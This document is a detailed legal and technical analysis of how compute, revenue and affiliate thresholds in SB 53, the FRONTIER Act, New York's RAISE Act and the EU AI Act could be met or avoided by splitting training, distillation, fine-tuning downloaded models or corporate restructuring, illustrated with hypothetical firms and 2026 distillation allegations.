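SB 53 covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. A developer that plans a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP but stops at 6 × 10^25 is therefore covered from the first day of the run, because it intends to use enough compute. A law that covered only companies that had finished training a frontier model would never cover this developer.

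The developer's status after it stops is less clear. It did start the training, but it hasn't used 10^26 FLOP and no longer intends to. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers* takes the view that once a developer qualifies for a model, it keeps its obligations for that model even if later compute use drops below the threshold. SB 53's definitions don't include this rule. The question matters little for the abandoned model, since the duty to publish a report on release applies only to frontier models, and a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP isn't one. If the developer resumed training and added 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would qualify.

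The FRONTIER Act keeps "initiated the training of" but drops "intends to use". It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer that stopped at 6 × 10^25 FLOP could argue that no frontier model existed, so it can't have started training one. A court might well reject this argument because it would give the word "initiated" almost no effect. Adding California's "intends to use" would remove the doubt.

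California's wording has its own weakness because the supervisor has to show what the developer intended. A company that approves its compute budget in instalments of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could say at the start that it intends to use only the first. The European test is more objective because it depends on what the developer can reasonably foresee. The developer must also estimate its compute before the large run begins, and a supervisor could compare that estimate with the number of chips the developer has reserved.

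### Three models in one product

Fir is a hypothetical developer with no affiliates and no earlier models. It trains three language models from scratch, each with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. All three can handle a wide range of tasks, but one is best at programming, one at biology and one at writing. Fir joins them with a router, a program that chooses a model for each request, and sells the result as a single chatbot. Routers are already ordinary commercial products, and Microsoft offers one that lets customers switch between models without changing their code.

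Whether a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers Fir depends on what the law counts.

| What the law counts | Fir's figure (FLOP) | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| The system that customers use | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| All the developer's training compute | At least 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act measure compute per model, counting an "original training run" and later changes to "a preceding foundation model". Neither has a clause that adds together the compute of models trained side by side, so Fir probably isn't a frontier developer under either of them. The FRONTIER Act's spending tests wouldn't cover Fir either, since they apply only above the compute threshold.

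California could counter that Fir's chatbot is one model, because SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that works out from its input how to produce outputs. The chatbot's training compute would then be 1.2 × 10^26. Fir would reply that the law refers to a single original training run, while the chatbot had three. Fir seems to have the better argument, because the clause on counting compute is more specific than the general definition.

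Splitting the work this way doesn't help Fir in Europe, where each of its models uses four times the threshold of 10^25. To get below it, Fir would have to divide the same compute among at least twelve models, which would probably make each one much weaker. But European law wouldn't add the models' compute together either. The European Commission's answers to common questions explain that the AI Act treats models as components of systems, and the compute threshold applies to the model. The power to designate a model below the threshold, described in the Commission's *General FAQ*, also applies to one model at a time.

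If Fir instead merged the parameters of its three models into one new model, the European guidelines would count the compute used to train all three, a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 is unclear on this point. Merging looks like a "material modification" of one of the models, but the merging itself may take very little compute, and the law doesn't specify whether the compute used to train the other two counts.

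Fir's chatbot might be nearly as dangerous as a single model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. By the usual formula, training a model of the same size on a third as much data takes a third of the compute. If a third of the large model's data would have been about programming, Fir's programming model could be trained on all of that material and nothing else. It would lack whatever the large model learned about programming from other subjects, but the two products might still be close in hacking ability. The large model would probably have a clearer advantage on a task that required expertise in both biology and programming.

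A law that applied the threshold to whole systems would cover Fir, but Fir could avoid this by removing the router and selling the three models separately. No single product would then exceed 4 × 10^25, though customers would lose some convenience. The law would also have to define which components belong to a system. An office program might include separate models for translation, speech and images, and counting them together could bring the program under the law even if it is no more dangerous than its parts.

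Adding up the models' training totals can overstate how much compute a developer used if the models share training. Suppose Fir's three models shared a first run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and each then received 1 × 10^25 FLOP of specialized training. Each model's total would still be 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the three totals would add up to 1.2 × 10^26, but Fir would have used only 6 × 10^25. A law that adds models together has to count their shared training only once.

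If the law counted all of a developer's training compute, it wouldn't matter how Fir divided that compute among models. Such a law would need to limit the period it counted, or any developer that stayed in business long enough would cross the threshold. It could also cover a company with thirty harmless models of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each. *Practical Principles* takes a middle course and counts all the compute in a project. The paper also suggests that legislators might regulate developers or "model families", but doesn't work out how. A rule for families would need to define them by more than common ancestry, because Fir trained each of its models from scratch.

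A developer that already has a model above 10^26 FLOP gains less from splitting the training of its next one. It remains a frontier developer because of the earlier model, so splitting avoids only the duties that apply to each new frontier model, such as the report due at release.

### One run at several sites

None of the three texts makes the total depend on where the computation happens. The European method of estimating compute from hardware, for example, gives the same figure whichever building the chips are in. If five data centers each perform 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of one run, the model's training compute is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

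Developers have ordinary reasons to split training across sites. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), Dean Ball points out that a developer might find it easier to get two gigawatts in each of five places than ten gigawatts in one.

When a developer spreads a training run over several sites, a cloud company knows how much of its own computing power the developer uses, but may not know about the rest of the run. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required data centers to check the identity of customers who used enough compute to train a covered model, and Ball warned that a divided run might not trigger the check at any of them. The developer would still have to meet its own obligations. Splitting the run lowers p, the chance in the earlier cost comparison that the supervisor establishes a breach, but it doesn't make the breach lawful. A developer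 that reports the compute from all five sites has not avoided any obligations. If it leaves some out, it is in the same position as Birch, the hypothetical firm that under-reported its run. Ball didn't worry much that leading AI companies would hide their runs, but was less sure about other companies.

Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that recent advances could let developers train frontier-scale models on dispersed hardware without a large data center. One proposed remedy is to require owners of large computing clusters to register them, with thresholds for both computing power and memory.

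### Whether any developer has done this

No developer is publicly known to have split a training run, or replaced one model with several, to escape a coverage threshold. This is weak evidence about what developers will do, because the laws are new. A lawful split also wouldn't lead to an enforcement case, and developers rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to notice that a split has happened.

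Some developers may stay below the American threshold without splitting their training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and often considerably less. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement concerned most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. Nothing in the exchange suggests that Anthropic divided its training to get these figures.

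## Distillation and building on another firm's model

A developer can also stay below a compute threshold by building on an existing model. It can train a new model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), or take a trained model's parameters and keep training them. Either way, much of the compute behind the finished model was used in an earlier training run, and lawmakers have to decide whether that compute counts toward the threshold.

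### Why a student needs less compute

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns which token came next in a passage. A teacher model can also supply its estimated probability for every other possible token. If the passage reads "the patient asked the nurse", the student model learns that "doctor" would have fitted almost as well as "nurse" and that "banana" would not. Epoch AI explains that, with a strong teacher, this can give more capability per FLOP of student training than ordinary pre-training does.

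Outsiders usually see only the text that a teacher writes, but training on that text saves compute too. If a model in reinforcement learning solves a certain kind of problem once in 50 attempts, it has to write about 50 solutions to find one worth learning from. A student that trains on the teacher's correct solutions doesn't have to generate the 49 failed attempts.

DeepSeek measured the effect of distillation in January 2025. It used its reasoning model R1 to prepare about 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller, freely downloadable model, on them. The resulting model scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no examples from R1, it scored only 47%.

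The fine-tuning probably took very little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student read each one twice (both figures are assumptions), the usual formula gives

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, that costs about $1,700. But the student was already a strong model, which Alibaba had pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 2,000 times the compute used for the distillation. Distillation replaced a long course of reinforcement learning here, not the pre-training. It can also save pre-training compute. Epoch cites DistilBERT, a language model from before the chatbot era, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

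### Owners, customers and outsiders

Ginkgo is a hypothetical developer that has trained a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It uses the teacher to generate training data, which takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and trains a student model on the data with another 5 × 10^24 FLOP. California still treats Ginkgo as a frontier developer because of the teacher. But the student is not a frontier model, so Ginkgo can release it without the report that California requires for each new frontier model. If Ginkgo sells only student models and keeps the teacher in-house, it never has to publish such a report.

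This would not be unusual for an AI company. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes frontier labs as routinely distilling their own models into cheaper versions for customers, and Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly from its larger Behemoth. Developers would do this even without a threshold, because small models are faster and cheaper to run.

A customer can also distill a model with its owner's permission. Microsoft, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write training data for phi-4. Such a customer may never train anything large itself, and it isn't covered just because the teacher is. A supervisor could at least trace the arrangement through the contract and invoices. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would count the compute used to answer purchased queries. If the seller wouldn't disclose that figure, the customer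 could estimate it from the market price of computing. A law could also require the seller to tell the customer that the teacher is a frontier model, since the customer may have no other way of knowing.

A firm that distills a rival's model without permission has no such contract, and it couldn't report the student model's origin without admitting that it broke the rival's terms of service. The rival may be the only party able to notice.

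### The allegations of 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said in February 2026 that Chinese companies were harvesting their intellectual property in coordinated campaigns, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). Anthropic published the most detailed figures. It accused three laboratories that month, and in June it told US senators that Alibaba had run a larger campaign, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

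| Accused firm | Date of allegation | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 across the three firms |
| Moonshot | February | Over 3.4 million | (as above) |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | (as above) |
| Alibaba | June | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 |

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* later gave a much higher figure for Alibaba, 151 million training queries.

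None of the first three firms accused had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not responded to the state-run Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the June allegation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

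Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that Moonshot drew on Anthropic's Fable in developing Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied in July that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. The exchange appears in 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a Chinese financial news story. Xia's timeline is too short because Anthropic first released Fable before June 12, when the government forced it offline. But researchers interviewed by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* pointed to a lack of evidence for Kratsios's claim, and some credited K3's technical innovations.

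In a joint advisory on September 8, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) lists the firms named as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, none of which responded immediately, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* counts six. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use.

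Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much those exchanges improved anyone's model. EconoTimes adds that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI sector depends on distillation. The accused firms' motive was to catch up, and no one has alleged that they were trying to avoid a coverage threshold.

Training a student model on the outputs of such a campaign would take little compute. If each of the 29 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, and a developer trained a model with 100 billion active parameters once on all those tokens, the training would take about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the American threshold. A supervisor who tracked only the student's total compute would therefore see little change.

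*Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) notes that current US export controls don't cover unauthorized distillation at scale. In its June framework, Anthropic proposed a channel for covered developers to report distillation attacks to the government and to one another. A supervisor could use those reports to identify student models worth testing, although the reports would come from competitors of the firms that developed those models.

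### New York's deleted clause

New York briefly had a rule aimed at distilled models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. Under the version the legislature had passed, a model counted as a frontier model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. A model distilled from a frontier model also qualified if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, explains that "knowledge distillation" meant a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

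This definition didn't depend on permission, so it would have applied to students made by owners, customers or outsiders. It covered both text and probabilities. But the $5 million floor was high for a technique whose appeal is its low cost. At $2 a chip-hour, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of the Qwen model would have cost a tiny fraction of the $5 million. Even with Alibaba's pre-training included, the total would have been about $3.9 million, so the clause would not have covered the student even if R1 had been a frontier model.

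The act also placed its duties only on "large developers". According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, these were firms that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million on compute in total. A firm whose only frontier model was a student model with $6 million in compute costs would have had no duties under the act. It would have had to train 17 such models to become a large developer through distillation alone.

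So the clause would have done little about cheap imitators. It would mainly have affected companies like Ginkgo, if they had spent enough on training. Such a company would have had to publish a safety protocol covering an expensive student before releasing it. The original act also barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and that ban would have applied to the student too.

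Hochul signed another bill on March 27, 2026 that removed the clause. She had made her December signature conditional on an agreement to amend the act, and had attached a memo setting out her concerns. Cooley says most of the changes, including the new definitions, were made to bring New York into line with California. New York copied California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. Neither Cooley nor Levi and colleagues report an objection specific to the distillation clause. New York may have dropped it simply because California had nothing like it.

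New York also faced federal pressure. Eight days before Hochul signed the original act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Sharing a definition with California makes compliance easier, but New York could have kept the distillation clause as an addition to California's wording, as it did with its stricter incident deadlines. Some safety advocates complained that the amendments as a whole considerably weakened the act.

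The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, including "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office might use this power to ask large developers about the student models they release. It seems doubtful that it could classify student models as frontier models again, since the legislature had just removed the definition that covered them.

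### Derivatives in SB 1047

The California Legislature's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) set detailed rules for modified copies of a model but not for models distilled from it. Under the bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer. Below that amount of compute, the result was a "covered model derivative". The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

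The wording counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million fell into neither group. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, because most modifications are cheap.

A student was not a derivative either, because the bill defined derivatives as copies of a covered model and a student has its own parameters. The provision closest to distillation required developers to plan for the possibility that someone might use their model to "create another covered model" in a harmful way. It didn't apply to a student trained with 10^25 FLOP, which wouldn't have been a covered model. The first version of New York's act imposed a similar testing duty, but that duty could apply to small students because the act classed them as frontier models.

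### Whether to count the teacher

Legislators could avoid a special clause for distillation by adding the teacher model's training compute to the student's. Before *Practical Principles*, the only public guidance on compute accounting came from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's voluntary association. According to *Practical Principles*, that guidance would count only end-to-end training, which leaves out the teacher. The paper calls this a loophole and would count the teacher's compute if the developer trained the teacher as part of its project.

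The paper's example is DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of developing R1, the model from which V3 had learned. The paper argues that if a law counted costs the same way, developers would move as much of their work as they could into the exempt stages.

The European Commission takes a middle position by counting the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher model, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The three approaches give very different totals for Ginkgo's student model.

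| What counts | Total for the student (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Also the teacher's writing of training data, as in Europe | 8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Also the teacher's training | 2.08 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Under the European rule, the compute total depends heavily on how the developer builds the student, even if the resulting models are equally capable. If Ginkgo made the student by cutting away part of the teacher's parameters and training what remained, the compute used to train those parameters would count, and the total would exceed 2 × 10^26. If it started from random parameters and trained on the teacher's outputs, the total would be 8 × 10^24.

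There are reasonable grounds for excluding the teacher's compute from a student's total. A developer may train one teacher and twenty students, most of them too small to be dangerous, and counting the teacher's compute toward each student would put all twenty above the threshold. Dividing that compute among the students would be worse, because Ginkgo could then avoid coverage by making more of them. With three students, each would carry about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP of the teacher's training, and all three would be below 10^26.

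A customer may also not know how much compute went into a teacher model, and an outsider will know even less. This argument doesn't apply to a developer that trained the teacher itself. Ginkgo has the figure in its records, so it would be reasonable to require Ginkgo to count it.

### Further training of a downloadable model

A company that downloads another firm's model and keeps training it starts with all the abilities the original developer paid for. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company counts as the provider of a new model only if its changes are significant. The indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than one-third of the compute used to train the original.

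Suppose Hazel, another hypothetical company, downloads a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 4 × 10^25:

8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.7 × 10^25

Hazel's addition is half the original compute, above the one-third threshold, so Hazel becomes a provider. Because the original compute is also above 10^25, Hazel takes on the duties for models with systemic risk. If it had added 2.6 × 10^25 instead, it would have stayed below one-third, even though the combined total would have been 1.06 × 10^26.

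If Hazel doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes one-third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Hazel could then add only about an eighth as much compute before becoming a provider as it could if it knew the original's compute, so it would benefit from choosing a base model whose developer had published that figure.

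Because the rule uses a ratio, it allows the most additional compute for the largest models. A company that modifies a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP can add 9 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider. A firm that trained a model from scratch with an eighth of that added compute would exceed the European systemic-risk threshold. The ratio is also high for reasoning training, since DeepSeek achieved R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics with only a fifth as much compute as the original model's training took. A downstream company that did the same would not become a provider on this test.

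SB 53 doesn't specify whether another company's original training run counts, so Hazel's position is unclear. If that run counts, Hazel has a model of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and is a frontier developer. If only Hazel's own work counts, the total is 4 × 10^25 FLOP and Hazel is not a frontier developer. New York copied this language. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or otherwise materially modify frontier models to assess whether the law covers them, but doesn't say whether it does.

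Both readings have awkward results. If the first developer's compute counts, a student who spends $50 fine-tuning a downloaded frontier model might become a frontier developer. If it doesn't, a company can start with another firm's model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP and use almost that much compute to train it further without being covered. The results also change if Hazel starts with a larger model.

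| Rule | 8 × 10^25 base, plus 4 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 base, plus 4 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| European one-third test | Hazel becomes a provider | Hazel does not |
| SB 53, counting the base | Covered | Covered |
| SB 53, counting only Hazel's work | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 1047's fine-tuning rule | Did not apply, because the base was not a covered model | Hazel becomes the developer of a new covered model |

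SB 1047 used a fixed amount, so it covered Hazel when the base model was large and dangerous but not when it was just below the threshold. The European ratio does the reverse. *Practical Principles* suggests that regulators might want a separate rule for further training of an open model already above the threshold, and cites SB 1047 as an example.

Companies do add this much compute. The coding company Cursor released its model Composer 2 in March 2026 and acknowledged that it had started from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the finished model's compute came from the base, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base model's, or nine times what the European test requires. By the usual formula, Kimi K2.5 took roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put Composer 2 at about 2.4 × 10^25. That is above the European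 threshold but well below the American one, whichever way a court reads SB 53.

### Harmless students

A broad distillation rule could cover many harmless models. Companies use large models to train small ones that sort email or answer questions about refunds. Much of the text on the web now comes from AI systems, so almost any new language model has learned something from a frontier model's outputs. A rule that covered all of these models would impose oversight on the low-risk developers that thresholds are meant to exempt.

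DeepSeek's results support this objection. The company trained student models of several sizes on the same 800,000 examples. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6%, a 7-billion-parameter model 55.5%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model 28.9%. Training on a strong model's outputs doesn't guarantee a strong student, so a rule based only on a model's origins would treat very different models alike.

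New York's clause was much narrower than that. Its $5 million floor would have excluded hobbyists and most businesses, and a refund chatbot doesn't have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to a frontier model. That phrase could still have caused disputes, since a student model might match its teacher at hacking but be poor at everything else. The cost floor is a poor way to protect harmless developers because it also exempts dangerous students that cost less than $5 million. Testing what a student can do would better separate the harmless models from the dangerous ones.

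The few companies that own frontier models could be responsible for most of that testing. They could test each student model before releasing it, and require similar tests from customers they allow to distill. A small business that trained a refund chatbot on licensed outputs would then need to do little more than follow its contract, and its supplier could waive the test for a model that was obviously too small to matter. This arrangement wouldn't cover a firm that distilled without permission, so a supervisor would need the power to test that firm's finished model regardless of how much compute the firm had reported.

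## Corporate restructuring

Revenue and spending tests measure a single company, so a group of companies may be able to change the result by moving activities between them, as banks and swap dealers have sometimes done. The group could train a model in one company, collect the revenue in another, and own both through a third. California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and the federal FRONTIER Act address this by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's. This works only if the companies count as affiliates, which depends on who controls whom.

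The three texts combine affiliates' money but not their compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and transfers it to a sister company, which trains it further with another 4 × 10^25. As with Hazel, the hypothetical firm that kept training a downloaded model, it is unclear whether the first run counts toward the second company's total, even though the same parent paid for both runs.

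### Two definitions of "affiliate"

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, use many of the same words to define an affiliate.

| Element | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be an affiliate | "a person" | "an entity" |
| A company above the developer | "controlling" | "Controls another entity through an intermediary" |
| A company below it | "controlled by" | "Is through such intermediary controlled by such other entity" |
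| A sister company | "under common control with" | "Is through such intermediary under common control with such other entity" |
| Direct control | "directly or indirectly" | Not mentioned |
| Companies in between | "through one or more intermediaries" | "an intermediary" |

All three parts of the FRONTIER Act's definition of "affiliate" mention an intermediary, and none mentions direct control. On a literal reading of the bill, a parent company that directly owns all the shares of an AI laboratory is therefore not its affiliate, but it would be if it owned the laboratory through a holding company.

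Sister companies with the same direct parent are a closer case, because a court could treat the parent as the intermediary. But a company has to satisfy only one of the three parts, and the second and third refer to "such intermediary", which only the first part introduces.

A court might well reject this reading, since Congress would have little reason to count a grandparent company's revenue and ignore a parent's. But a developer whose status depended on its parent's revenue could still argue for it, and Congress could rule it out by adding a few words.

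American securities law already has suitable wording. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *17 CFR 230.405* (2016) covers a person that controls another "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries". The comma after "directly" shows that only indirect control needs an intermediary. SB 53 puts its comma after "indirectly", which leaves room for a weak argument that direct control needs an intermediary too. That reading would make the word "directly" redundant. The FRONTIER Act doesn't contain the word "directly", so the same rebuttal isn't available there.

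The difference between "person" and "entity" probably matters less. A founder who personally owns two companies may not be an "entity", but the companies could still be under common control, since the bill doesn't specify who must control them.

### What counts as control

The definitions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't explain what "control" means. A securities rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines it as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or other means. Another federal rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Affiliate* (2026), treats two companies as affiliates if one "has the power to control" the other, even if it never uses that power. A court could borrow either approach, but a large investor may not have control under either.

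Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent 15 months investigating whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. British merger law distinguishes "material influence" over a company's policy from "de facto control", the ability to determine that policy. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, held an exclusive license to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, and had been its only supplier of computing power for years. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence but not control.

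Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI's management and could not appoint a director. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Microsoft was told less than an hour before the public announcement. OpenAI had also raised money from other investors and made deals that didn't suit Microsoft. In January 2025 the companies loosened their exclusive computing arrangement, and the CMA counted this as further evidence that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

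This decision applied British merger law, so an American court wouldn't have to follow it, but it suggests that an investor can put billions of dollars into a developer, and supply all its computing, without becoming its affiliate. OpenAI's revenue was about $3.5 billion in 2024, so it would exceed California's $500 million threshold on its own. But for a laboratory with revenue of $60 million, affiliate status could determine whether an investor's revenue counts toward the threshold. Microsoft's revenue was $245 billion in its 2024 financial year.

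The CMA found no "bright line" between influence and control, and had to read internal documents to see how the partnership worked in practice. A supervisor could hardly do that for every developer each year, let alone each month, when a developer's status is recalculated under the FRONTIER Act. A new cloud contract may also be enough to change who controls a developer, even if no one sells a share.

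A joint venture's spending may not count toward any other company's total. OpenAI's Stargate Project, a joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX, planned to invest an initial $100 billion in AI infrastructure. If four companies each owned a quarter of such a venture and none could outvote the others, it might not be an affiliate of any of them. A developer that rented the venture's computers to train a model would still have to count the rent under the FRONTIER Act, but if the venture charged less than it cost to provide the computing, the developer's figures would not include the difference.

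### A laboratory with no revenue

Ironwood is a hypothetical research company that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It has no revenue and spends $1.2 billion a year of investors' money on AI development. Another company, Juniper, has an exclusive license to sell access to the model and pays Ironwood nothing for it. Juniper earns $900 million a year from customers and has never trained a model. Both companies' figures have been steady for three years.

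| Test | One owner controls both | Separate owners |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York, large developer | Ironwood is covered, with $900 million in combined revenue | Not covered, because Ironwood has no revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Ironwood is covered, with $2.7 billion in combined revenue over 36 months, if the companies count as affiliates | Not covered, because Ironwood has no revenue |
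| Spending of more than $1 billion a year, with no revenue test | Ironwood is covered | Ironwood is covered |

If Ironwood and Juniper have separate owners, Ironwood still owes the basic duties because of its model's training compute. Licensing the model to Juniper makes it available to a third party, so Ironwood must publish a release report. But neither company owes the heavier duties, and Juniper owes no duties at all, even though it deals with the customers and is better placed to notice misuse.

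A spending test has the same result in both columns because training costs money no matter where the revenue goes. Ironwood could try to move its spending to a separately owned contractor, but it would have to pay the contractor, and a test that counted those payments would still cover Ironwood.

If Ironwood and Juniper have separate owners, Ironwood's investors will have paid for a model that earns money for someone else, and they'll want a return. Any license fee Juniper pays is revenue for Ironwood. Ironwood could accept up to $500 million a year without becoming a large developer in California, but under the FRONTIER Act the limit would be only $50 million over three years. The bill's low revenue floor, which does little good elsewhere, therefore makes this arrangement harder to use.

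The investors could avoid the fee by owning shares in both companies. Suppose ten funds each own 10% of Ironwood and 10% of Juniper. The funds receive Juniper's profits directly, and no single fund controls either company. Unless the funds coordinate, it is hard to identify anyone who controls both companies.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* may cover this arrangement. It copies SB 53's definition of an affiliate but also defines a "person" to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert". If the ten funds agreed on how to run the two companies, New York could treat the funds as one person that controls both. It might even argue that Ironwood and Juniper are a group acting in concert, and so a single developer with $900 million in revenue. That argument seems weak, because any two companies with a contract cooperate to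 some extent. SB 53's definitions don't include "person", although the vetoed SB 1047 used the same "acting in concert" wording as New York.

### Deals that separate or combine developers

Microsoft and OpenAI once had an arrangement similar to Ironwood and Juniper's. Under their 2019 agreements, OpenAI developed the technology and only Microsoft was responsible for commercializing the results of the partnership. New agreements in 2021 let OpenAI sell products too. The CMA describes the partnership as a way to fund OpenAI and collaborate on research and supercomputing. The companies can't have designed the 2019 arrangement to avoid an AI coverage threshold, because it predates the European and American thresholds by years.

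A company can also acquire a developer's staff and technology without buying the developer. In March 2024 Microsoft hired some employees of Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, and acquired some of its assets. Microsoft said it made the hires to build up its consumer AI products. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the deal under its merger rules and cleared it.

A deal like this could separate a frontier model from its legal duties, because SB 53, New York's law and the FRONTIER Act place those duties on whoever trained the model. If Ironwood's staff and model moved to a company that had never trained a large model, Ironwood would still be the frontier developer, though it might have no employees left. The new company could sell the model without becoming a frontier developer. If it trained the model further, its status would be less clear, for the same reason as Hazel's.

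Combining companies usually increases the revenue that counts toward a coverage threshold. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and Elon Musk's stated reason was to build data centers in space. If Musk already controlled both companies, they were affiliates under SB 53 before the deal, and SpaceX's revenue already counted toward xAI's total. The merger simplifies the revenue calculation but does not help xAI avoid it.

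SB 53 counts the revenue that a developer "together with its affiliates" had in the preceding calendar year, but it does not specify the date on which a company has to be an affiliate. Suppose a laboratory earned $80 million last year and its parent earned $20 billion, but the parent sold its controlling stake on December 15. If affiliation is determined on January 1, the laboratory drops to the lower tier about two weeks after the sale. If affiliation at any time during the preceding year counts, the laboratory stays in the upper tier for another year. The FRONTIER Act leaves the same question open for its 36-month period.

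A developer can also move to another country. The start-up Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025, a move that news reports linked to American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI. Moving its headquarters wouldn't exempt a developer from New York's law, which covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. The reach of California's SB 53 is less certain. Cooley notes that the law has no express territorial limit, but that California courts generally presume that state laws don't apply outside the state.

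These deals show that developers can separate training from sales, or a model from the company that trained it, for ordinary commercial reasons. None of them is evidence that a developer restructured to escape a coverage threshold.

### Looking past the corporate form

Companies are normally responsible only for their own debts, so a group can limit its losses by putting a risky activity in a company with few assets. California's SB 1047 would have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" in some cases and make affiliated companies jointly and severally liable, so the state could have collected the whole amount from any of them.

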